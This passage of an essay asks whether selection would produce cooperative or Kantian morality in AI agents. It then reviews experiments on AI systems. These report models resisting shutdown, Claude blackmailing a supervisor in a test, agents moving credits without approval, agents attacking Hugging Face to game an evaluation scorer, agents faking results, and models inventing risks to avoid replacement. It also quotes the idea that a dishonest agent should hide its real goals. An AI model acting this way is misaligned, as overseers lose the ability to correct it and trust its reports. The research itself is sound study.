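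The theorem is about behaviour, so a type that plays the same strategies for other reasons earns just as much. *The Paradox of Strategic Altruism* (2026) similarly argues that assortative matching can select cooperative behaviour in agents that never consciously follow a rule like the Golden Rule. The Kantian term also changes nothing when an agent's payoff doesn't depend on what others do, so in that case a selfish type survives at any level of assortativity.

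### Copies and strangers

Relatives are the classic case of assortative matching. If children inherit their preferences from one parent or the other at random, σ is 1/2 for full siblings and 1/4 for half-siblings. Assortative matching can also arise without genes. If schools teach students how to behave in business, and graduates go into partnership with a former schoolmate 30 per cent of the time and otherwise choose partners at random, σ is 0.3.

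The same reasoning applies to software. Suppose nine in ten of an AI system's dealings are with copies of itself and the rest are with agents drawn at random. A new lineage of defectors with the same pattern of dealings would average 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.4, while the cooperators around it would get 3. The economist Theodore Bergstrom, whose work Alger and Weibull build on, found that evolution favours strategies that look fully Kantian when siblings reproduce asexually, much as programs do when they are copied.

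But copies don't cooperate just because they share most of their code. If a fault turns one copy in a fleet of a thousand into a defector, it will meet 999 cooperators and get 5 from each. If the developer is impressed by its results and puts more copies of it among the old ones, as it might when testing a new version, defection spreads. Defection fails only if the altered copies mostly deal with one another, as they do when the developer updates the whole fleet at once.

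When strangers meet at random, σ is 0, and selection favours pure selfishness. *From Outcome-Based to Language-Based Preferences* (2022) concludes that people should show less morality in markets than among business partners or co-authors, if markets match people less assortatively. Alger and Weibull expect the same person to be quite moral at home and quite selfish at the market. Machines could likewise behave morally toward their own copies but selfishly toward everyone else, including people.

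### Repeated dealings and reputation

Suppose strangers are paired at random, but after each round of the same prisoner's dilemma they play another round together with probability d. Each cooperates until the other defects, then never cooperates again. Two such agents get 3 in every round. An agent that defects from the start gets 5 once and 1 in each later round, which averages 5 − 4d per round, so defecting gains it nothing if d is at least 1/2. This is the same formula as for relatives, because in both cases defectors end up facing defection, either from relatives who also defect or from a partner who retaliates.

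This kind of direct reciprocity may be less common in nature than its fame suggests. In a talk published with *Creating a Cooperative Future* (2009), Omohundro says that biologists who looked for it found two examples. Vampire bats share blood with bats that have shared with them, and some ravens do the same with information about food. Reputation covers far more cases because the reward for helping can come from a third party.

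Reputation depends on people judging one another in compatible ways. Suppose Anna refuses to help Ben because he cheated someone. Carl didn't see the cheating, so he decides that Anna is mean and refuses to help her, and disagreement about who deserves help spreads. Earlier models suggested that private judgements would ruin cooperation in this way. *The evolution of moral rules in a model of indirect reciprocity* finds that cooperation can survive them if interactions last long enough, because some moral rules suppress disagreement over time. Selection can then keep rules under which agents cooperate.

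None of this protects someone whom nobody will meet again and whose complaints nobody will hear. Reputation would stop a machine from robbing its weak neighbour only if its other trading partners found out and objected.

### Being recognisably trustworthy

The philosopher David Gauthier argued in *Morals by Agreement* (1986) that a disposition to keep agreements can benefit an agent even in a single meeting. He contrasted the *straightforward maximiser*, which does whatever benefits it most, with the *constrained maximiser*, which cooperates with anyone it expects to cooperate in return, even when it could gain by cheating, and defects against everyone else. He assumed only that agents can detect each other's dispositions better than by guessing, even if imperfectly.

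How much better they need to do depends on how many constrained maximisers there are. Suppose that in the prisoner's dilemma above, constrained maximisers recognise each other and cooperate in 80 per cent of their meetings, and a straightforward maximiser exploits a constrained one in 20 per cent of theirs. In all other meetings, both defect. If half the population is constrained, the constrained agents average 1.7 and the straightforward ones 1.4. If only a tenth is constrained, the constrained agents average 0.98 and the straightforward ones 1.08. The two types do equally well when a fifth is constrained. So a few trustworthy agents scattered among cheats will disappear, unless they start out in a cluster or can choose whom to deal with.

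Gauthier also claimed that if it is rational to adopt this disposition, it is rational to act on it, even when cheating would benefit the agent more. Many philosophers reject that inference. But selection can favour the disposition whether or not keeping one's word is rational, because a constrained agent still benefits from being trusted.

Wang and Wu (2023), in *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice*, study agents that can choose their partners and leave for better ones. Selfish agents may get stuck in inefficient arrangements. Agents that maximise only the joint payoff avoid this, but others can exploit them because they may accept a bad share. One type that does better puts efficiency first and its own payoff second. If it gets too little, it can leave, find another of its kind, and split the payoff equally.

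That works when agents can see each other's types. When types are hidden, an agent that leaves its partner may end up with an impostor, so this type can lose its advantage. The type that Wang and Wu call *parochial efficient* keeps its advantage. It gets utility only from dealing with its own kind, so it always has a reason to leave outsiders and find its own kind. Within that group, it maximises the joint payoff. Wang and Wu describe parochialism as selfishness at the level of the group. Partner choice can therefore select for agents that are generous to one another and place no value on dealings with anyone else.

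Selection doesn't always favour cooperation when agents can see each other's preferences, either. In an example from *Evolutionarily stable preferences* (Alger, 2023), two people fish in the same lake, and each one's fishing leaves less for the other. If both care only about their own catch, each puts in an effort of 4 and gets a payoff of 16. If one of them is instead spiteful, and counts half of the other's payoff as a loss, he puts in about 4.5. The other can see that he is spiteful and will fish hard, so she cuts back to about 3.9. He ends up with slightly more than 16 and she with about 15. In teamwork, where one person's effort makes the other's more productive, selection instead favours some visible altruism.

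### Promises and readable programs

An agent that guards its final goals can still have a reason to add a new one. Bostrom points out that it might miss good deals because potential partners don't trust it to do its part. It could solve this by adopting a final goal of honouring its earlier commitments and letting others verify that it has adopted this goal. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent whose partners expect it to cheat gets a payoff of 1. If both agents can prove that they will keep a promise to cooperate, each gets 3.

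The change affects how the agent behaves. If the instrumental trader described earlier had promised to keep trading, and keeping promises had become a final goal that outweighed the gain from seizing its neighbour's goods, it would leave them alone even when it was almost certain to succeed. Its original calculation about trust would no longer matter. But it would owe this restraint only to those it had found worth making a promise to.

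A verified change of goals can also support a threat. Omohundro notes that an agent may benefit from giving itself a desire for retribution, because thieves will then believe that it will retaliate even when doing so leaves it worse off. The same method would work for a blackmailer. He adds that the best strategy for a dishonest agent is to convince others that it has one utility function while hiding its real one.

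Machines might be able to rule this out by showing each other their source code, which people can't do. Omohundro suggests that an agent that would rather not reveal everything could build a simpler agent to act for it, like an escrow service whose workings both sides can inspect.

The simplest cooperative program of this kind reads the other player's code, cooperates if that code is identical to its own, and defects otherwise. Two players who both submit it get 3 each. A player who submits anything else faces a program that defects and gets at most 1, so neither has a reason to switch. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz named such a situation a *program equilibrium*. This one is fragile, because two otherwise identical programs will defect against each other if one contains an extra blank line.

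Mihály Bárász and colleagues (2014) found a more robust solution. Their program searches for a proof that the other program will cooperate with it, and cooperates if it finds one. Two such programs cooperate with each other, even though each one's cooperation depends on the other's, because of a result in logic called Löb's theorem. According to the theorem, if a formal system can prove that a statement is true if provable, then it can prove the statement itself. Here the statement is "both programs cooperate". If there were a proof of it, each program would find the proof and cooperate, which would make the statement true. The system can prove this conditional, so by the theorem it can prove the statement, and both programs find the proof and cooperate.

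The proof-searching program never cooperates with a defector, but it does cooperate with a naive program that cooperates with everyone. Bárász and colleagues designed another program that cooperates with the proof-searching program but defects against the naive one, which earns it a payoff of 5 instead of 3. If naive programs were common, selection would favour the program that exploits them.

A program that cooperates only when it can prove the other party will cooperate would defect against every human, because it can't read a person's code. People would also struggle to verify a machine's promises. The behaviour of modern AI systems depends on billions of learned numbers, and a person who has all of them may still not know what the system will do. Experiments are needed to find out how such systems actually treat each other.

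### How far this is from respect

Selected cooperation depends on how often you meet someone, what he can see of your intentions, and what he could do to you, whereas Kantian respect depends on none of these. When one agent has more bargaining power, even reliable cooperation may be on very unequal terms. Suppose a strong agent proposes to a weak one that they alternate between games in which both cooperate and games in which only the weak one does. If the weak one refuses, the strong one will defect every time. The strong agent averages 4 and the weak one 1.5, which is better than the 1 it would get by refusing. Reciprocity can sustain this arrangement as well as an equal one.

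Omohundro suggests that a weak agent might protect itself by becoming so complicated that a stronger one would waste too many resources trying to outwit it, since hard problems are generally easier to set than to solve. At most, the stronger agent would leave it alone. Gauthier accepted that those who have nothing to contribute fall outside a morality based on mutual advantage.

*Homo moralis* is not a clear exception. It seems to take everyone into account by asking what would happen if everyone did the same, but it uses this question differently from Kant. Millgram (2003), in *Does the Categorical Imperative Give Rise to a Contradiction in the Will?*, describes the question as one phase of the deliberation on which Kant insists. Kant applies it to maxims, which include a person's purpose, while *homo moralis* applies it to strategies and compares their payoffs. The economist John Roemer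 has a related theory of "Kantian optimization". When critics pointed out that it selects actions and not maxims, Roemer presumed in *Response to Braham and van Hees, Sher, Vallentyne, and Laslier* that they were right.

The calculation also counts only the players' payoffs. If two machines with k = 1 could rob a village together, each would consider what it would get if both joined in, but not what the villagers would lose. Similarly, the prisoners in the original story "cooperate" with each other by refusing to confess to the police.

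Universalising differs from concern even in how it treats the other player. Alger and Weibull credit an example to the economist Ariel Rubinstein, in which a traveller visits a country where everyone always takes the first of two actions. With one choice of numbers, two people who both take the first action get 0.5 each. If the visitor takes the second action instead, he gets 1 and the local gets 2. A selfish visitor takes the second action because 1 is more than 0.5, and an altruist takes it because it is better for both of them. A visitor with k = 1 chooses the strategy that would be best if both people followed it, which is to take the first action 60 per cent of the time. The local then gets an average of 1.1, compared with 2 from the selfish visitor.

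The model also assumes that either agent could be the one who needs help. Suppose one of two agents is in trouble, and the other can give up 1 to provide a benefit of 4. If chance decides who is in trouble, a general practice of helping gives everyone an average of 1.5 per meeting, and *homo moralis* helps whenever k is at least 1/4. The model does not cover a machine that knows it will never be in trouble, which is the situation in which people would most want a powerful machine to respect them. Even if every agent in its position helped, the machine would lose 1 each time and get nothing back.

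### Useful origins, sincere motives

A defender of selected morality can reply that this comparison confuses where a disposition comes from with what it is like to have it. Alger distinguishes the *ultimate* driver of behaviour, natural selection, from the *proximate* driver, the agent's own preferences. *Homo moralis* cares about acting in a way that everyone could adopt, and doesn't work out how assortative its surroundings are before deciding what to do. If an agent keeps its promises because it values keeping them, it isn't insincere just because its ancestors benefited from being trusted.

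I think this reply succeeds as far as motives go. It also has consequences for behaviour, because a sincere disposition can operate outside the conditions that selected it. An agent that acquired k = 0.6 among its relatives will cooperate with a stranger who cooperates, because cooperating has a utility of 3 and defecting only 2.6, even though defecting would earn it a payoff of 5. But Alger and Weibull suspect that people who repeatedly meet random partners in a laboratory will often drift towards selfish play. Selection would also erode the disposition over generations if it kept lowering its holders' payoffs, though a machine that copied its goals exactly and rarely met strangers might keep it for a very long time.

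But an agent may be sincerely devoted to its own kind and feel nothing for anybody else. For selection to produce something closer to Kant's respect, a general habit of fair dealing would have to leave an agent better off than a habit of checking, before each deal, whether the other side could retaliate or tell anyone. For human beings it often may, because checking takes effort and they sometimes get it wrong. A machine that could check instantly and accurately would gain very little by being fair to everyone.

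## What experiments with AI agents show

Experiments with AI agents can show how present systems behave when they could resist shutdown, break rules, fight or share. They run for far less time than competition would need to produce descendants shaped by selection. Most of these experiments use *language models*, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers first train a language model to predict human-written text, then train it further to follow instructions and complete tasks. A language-model agent can also act, for example by running commands on a computer.

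An agent that avoids shutdown might do so for several reasons. It may have worked out that it can't finish its task once it is off, which is Omohundro's explanation. It may be imitating human writing, in which characters often fight for their lives. It may take its instructions to mean that the task matters more than the shutdown order. Or its training may have rewarded finishing tasks so often that it keeps working without reasoning about survival.

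More than one of these explanations can be true, but they predict different responses when researchers change the experiment. If an agent resists as a means to its goal, it should stop once resisting no longer serves that goal. If it is imitating stories, telling it that the situation is a game may change its behavior. If it has misunderstood its instructions, clearer instructions should reduce the resistance.

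### Resisting shutdown

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) describes how Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research gave 13 leading models a list of maths problems. Each model ran a command to fetch each problem. Partway through, it learned that running the command again would start a script that shut it down. Schlatter and colleagues counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88 to 95 per cent of trials.

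The models had been instructed to solve the problems, though, and had no reason to think that shutdown would do anything except interrupt their work. When the prompt included an instruction to comply with shutdown requests, resistance fell to 0 per cent in GPT-5 and 2 per cent in o3, but only to 72 per cent in Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2 per cent when the prompt gave that instruction priority over all others.

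Researchers at Google DeepMind then told three leading models that they could let the shutdown happen by continuing to ask for the next problem, and none of them resisted. Resistance also disappeared when the researchers said they would wipe the model and replace it with a more capable system. That would have given a model that valued its own survival more reason to resist.

So the experiment gives little support to the idea that these models value survival for its own sake. It is compatible with Omohundro's argument, which doesn't require that they do. A model whose only goal was to answer maths problems would resist shutdown for the same reason as the chess robot, and would stop resisting if its instructions put shutdown first. The results don't show whether the models reasoned in this way or had simply learned to keep going. Thorstad adds that the experiment used a single task in which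 nobody could be harmed, and that most of the results for models other than Grok 4 could count as evidence against widespread resistance.

Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude 4, a report on how the model behaved in tests, describes a more dramatic experiment. The model could infer from fictional emails that a supervisor planned to shut it down at five o'clock and was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. Blackmail was an effective means of avoiding shutdown, but a model that had learned to continue thrillers might write the same threat, because deadlines and guilty secrets are typical of thriller plots.

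### Breaking rules to finish a task

Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, tried to avoid such cues by using seven ordinary office tasks. In one, an agent had to keep a cloud service running despite a budget shortfall. It could follow the official procedure or take a shortcut by moving credits from another team without the finance department's approval. Ten models attempted each of the eight versions of every task three times, for a total of 1,680 runs.

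The models took the shortcut in 86 runs, or about 5 per cent. Two of Google's Gemini models accounted for 57 of these, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it. The differences between versions reveal more about the causes:

| Version of the tasks | Runs with the shortcut, out of 210 |
|---|---|
| Shortcut forbidden, official route open | 4 |
| Shortcut forbidden, official route blocked | 37 |
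| Shortcut allowed and useful | 17 |
| Shortcut allowed but useless | 1 |

Telling the models that success was critical did not change how often they took the shortcut. They took it mainly when it would complete the task, as one would expect if they were reasoning about means. A review of the records confirmed 83 cases in which the shortcut served the task, and in 74 of them the model had tried the official route first. One model, GLM-5.1, was 500 credits short, so it took them from another team and wrote that finance would reconcile the accounts later. Another, GPT-5.5, reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished.

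Instructions also affected the models' behavior. In a small follow-up with the official route blocked, the two Gemini models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. A reminder of the policy reduced this to 4.

The user set the goal in every task, and the models may have learned in training that finishing matters most. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues therefore say the results don't by themselves confirm the convergence thesis, which concerns a wide range of final goals. In an earlier benchmark, *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (2025), Yufei He and colleagues asked whether reinforcement learning makes models more likely to pursue instrumental goals. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues classify that benchmark as measuring a mixture of what models can do and what they tend to do, which makes it harder to use as evidence of a drive.

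In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI investigating the attack (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). They concluded that it "seemed primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer", the program that marked the test (quoted in SC Media UK, *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations*). This suggests that the agents were reasoning instrumentally to get a good mark, rather than acting on a wish to survive. But according to Redwood Research, the investigators' agreement with OpenAI covered only the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration, so they could not trace the motive back to training.

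METR, the research organisation where Wijk and Cotra work, has documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, left test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The attack therefore wasn't the only case of its kind, but the count doesn't measure how common such behaviour is, because it leaves out the runs in which nothing went wrong.

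### Fighting and sharing

Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, tested eight models in a world based on Sugarscape, a classic simulation in which simple agents compete for food on a grid. The agents used energy whether they moved or stood still, and died when it ran out. They could collect more energy, share it, reproduce, or kill other agents and take theirs. The prompt included these rules but no instruction to survive.

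In the harshest test, two agents started next to each other with 20 units of energy and no food. Standing still used one unit a step, so an agent could live about twice as long by killing the other immediately. GPT-4o attacked in 83 per cent of trials and two Gemini models in 50 per cent. The other five models never attacked, and Claude 3.5 Haiku gave energy away in 83 per cent of trials, although this shortened its life. All the percentages are multiples of one-sixth, which suggests each model had only about six trials.

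Masumori and Ikegami then added one sentence to the prompt: "You are a player in a simulation game." GPT-4o's attack rate fell to 17 per cent and Gemini 2.5 Flash's fell to zero, while Gemini 2.5 Pro still attacked in half its trials. They suggest that GPT-4o may have had a genuine survival instinct that the game setting switched off. But energy was just as useful in the game as before, so reasoning about means doesn't explain the change. Imitation of human writing explains it better, because people write about games differently from how they write about real danger.

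Masumori and Ikegami trace the behaviour to survival-oriented reasoning in human writing. In their prompt, they described attacking and killing as an option and asked agents for their "thoughts and feelings", which may have encouraged the behaviour. But they found similar behaviour in preliminary tests with milder words for the attack.

In another test, the researchers told agents to collect some treasure. GPT-4o always complied when the path was safe, but in only a third of trials when the path led through poison that the prompt described as deadly. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro always went through the poison, so their obedience evidently outweighed any concern for survival. GPT-4o's refusals are harder to interpret, because an agent that wanted only the treasure might also refuse if it expected to die before reaching it.

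A Kantian would hope to find generosity like Claude 3.5 Haiku's, since the other agent had little to offer in return. But all eight models learned from human writing, and GPT-4o behaved in nearly the opposite way. The difference probably comes from how their developers trained them, not from anything all agents share.

The simulation also shows that reproduction isn't enough for selection. When food was plentiful, GPT-4o-mini agents reproduced without being told to. Their offspring ran on the same model, so no inherited difference between agents could spread.

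### Judging one's own replacement

Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, looked for self-preservation in advice instead of actions. In each of 1,000 scenarios, they gave 23 models the test scores of an old system and a slightly better new one, and asked whether to switch. Each model answered twice, once in the role of each system. They counted a case as self-preservation if the model recommended keeping the old system when it played the old one, and switching when it played the new one.

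Thirteen of the 23 models reversed their advice in this way in more than 40 per cent of scenarios. The rates ranged from 3.5 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7 per cent for a version of Grok 4. When playing the old system, models often invented risks of switching that they dismissed when playing the new one. They did this most when the two systems' scores were close.

The models may have reversed their advice without any concern for self-preservation, simply by arguing for whichever system they had to play, as a lawyer might argue for a landlord one day and a tenant the next. This is especially plausible because nothing happened to them afterwards. Migliarini and colleagues compared the answers with those of the same models acting as outside evaluators, and found that playing the old system caused most of the distortion. Random error is therefore an unlikely explanation, but role-play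 could still account for the result, since a model might play a threatened system more vigorously than an ambitious one.

More reasoning usually reduced the bias. One version of the model Qwen3-30B reversed its advice in 77 per cent of scenarios, and a version trained to reason at length did so in 33 per cent. If the models' goal had been to stay in use, better reasoning should have helped them defend themselves more consistently. A model whose goal is to give good advice has reason to correct its bias, but so does a model that detects it is being tested. Adding the words "This is an evaluation" reduced the reasoning version's rate further, to about 20 per cent.

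The models resisted less when the new system was a version of themselves. Describing it as a fine-tuned version of the old one (the same model after further training) reduced the reasoning version's rate to 17 per cent. This fits Bostrom's view that a program may care less about any one copy than about its goals continuing. It is also consistent with brand loyalty. When models answered under their own names, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted replacement by Gemini 3 Pro in 89 per cent of trials, but by Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 27 per cent.

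A model can have a low rate of reversal without being fair. Under its own name, Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed to give way to nearly any challenger, including some with worse scores. Migliarini and colleagues suspect that its safety training went too far. Korsgaard wouldn't call this deference respect, because the model gave way whether or not the challenger had the better claim.

### Cooperation over generations

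Unlike the experiments above, the donor game in Vallinder and Hughes (2024), *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, let successful agents pass their strategies on to successors. Each of 12 agents began with 10 units of a resource. In every round, the agents met in pairs, one of them decided how much to give, and the other received twice that amount. No two agents met more than once, but the giver could see how generous the receiver had recently been. After 12 rounds, the richer half survived, and six new agents read the survivors' strategies before writing their own. This continued for ten generations.

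Vallinder and Hughes ran the experiment five times with each of three models, all now several generations old. Cooperation rose in three of the five Claude 3.5 Sonnet runs. It declined slightly in every GPT-4o run, and it rose and then collapsed in several Gemini 1.5 Flash runs. In the successful Claude runs, first-generation agents gave away at least 50 per cent of their resources on average, compared with 44 and 47 per cent in the other two Claude runs. Cooperation may therefore need a generous start, but five runs are too few to be sure.

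The agents had a clear instrumental reason to cooperate. The prompt told them to end up with as many units as possible and said that the best half would survive, and givers could reward a good reputation. One Claude agent in the tenth generation began by giving 62 per cent and gave less to anyone who had recently given under 24 per cent. Cooperation among Claude agents also increased less when givers could see only a receiver's own last donation, and not how earlier partners in the chain had behaved. Both results look more like indirect reciprocity than regard for those with nothing to give. Imitation may also have contributed, because the models may have learned from the extensive research on such games.

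Selection may not have caused the rise. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read, while new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. If each rewriting made strategies kinder, generosity could have increased even with survivors picked at random. Vallinder and Hughes acknowledge this possibility, but their experiment had no comparison group to test it.

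### Selection without strategy

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) compared AI agents in two simulated markets. Populations of 20 agents worked on arithmetic problems for 25 rounds. All the agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions that a model reads before each task. Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for every answer, right or wrong. In one market, agents paid a fine of 500 for each wrong answer. In the other, they paid no fines but paid one unit for each *token* of output (a word or part of a word).

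When an agent went bankrupt, a new agent replaced it, using a rewritten copy of a profitable agent's prompt. The agents had no memory and didn't know about the prices or the risk of bankruptcy. The comparison group had no money, and the researchers removed two of its agents at random each round.

At first, agents answered about 37 per cent of the problems correctly and used about 310 tokens each time. In the market with token charges, an agent that used that many would lose 210 units a round and go bankrupt in the fifth.

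| | Correct answers, first round | Correct answers, last round | Tokens per answer, last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fines for wrong answers | 37% | 94% | 443 |
| Charges for tokens | 37% | 10% | 160 |
| Random removal | 38% | 67% | 383 |

Accuracy also seemed to rise in the comparison group. This could have been chance, since there were only ten runs of each kind, but it shows why Vallinder and Hughes needed a similar check. Compared with that group, agents in the market with fines were clearly more accurate, and agents that paid for tokens were clearly briefer and less accurate.

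The agents in the second market didn't know that brevity helped them survive, so they couldn't have adopted it for that reason. They followed the prompts they had inherited, which by the end included orders such as "Silence is mandatory". In eight of the ten runs, every surviving agent descended from a single founder. As with the programs that renewed their leases, selection spread a habit that helped agents last.

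Accuracy fell in that market even though nobody had put a price on it. This model needs to write out its working to get difficult sums right, so selection for brevity also removed correct answers. Regard for others might disappear in the same way if it used up time or tokens, even if no customer objected to it. It could also spread as a side effect of a profitable habit.

Pilgrim and colleagues used only one model, adjusted the design after a pilot, and didn't let agents trade or talk. The experiment therefore can't show whether such agents would come to cheat or protect one another. Pilgrim and colleagues also describe a study by Zonghao Ying and colleagues in which agents bid for contracts and came to misrepresent their abilities, which won them more work. Those agents rewrote their own instructions after reflecting on how they had done. This is closer to instrumental reasoning than to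 selection, since there was no population in which some agents died out and others left successors.

### Training by developers

Training resembles selection in some ways. In reinforcement learning, a model's attempts at a task vary, and the developer adjusts the model to behave more like it did in the high-scoring ones. But the attempts don't compete for computers or customers, and they leave no copies of themselves. The developer also chooses the scoring rule and can change it after seeing the results.

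A lineage's success in competition depends on how many copies of it remain, whatever the reason. Suppose a developer has two coding assistants. The first scores slightly higher on coding tests, while the second is better at persuading customers to renew. Training on the tests would reinforce the first one's habits, but the market might fill with copies of the second. A developer can also reward restraint directly, even when it loses money, whereas competition would weed it out.

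Developers take part in a slower kind of selection when they retire unpopular models and build on successful ones. But the models in these experiments come from a small number of developers, most of whom tried to make them helpful and safe, and all the models learned from human writing. They are closer to Boudry's dogs than to selected descendants. One model may break rules in 17 per cent of runs and another in none, and such wide differences suggest that developers' choices still matter a great deal.

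Training becomes more like competition when developers score models on their success against rivals. Pilgrim and colleagues cite work by Batu El and James Zou, who trained models to win an audience's approval in a competitive setting and found that harmful behaviour also increased.
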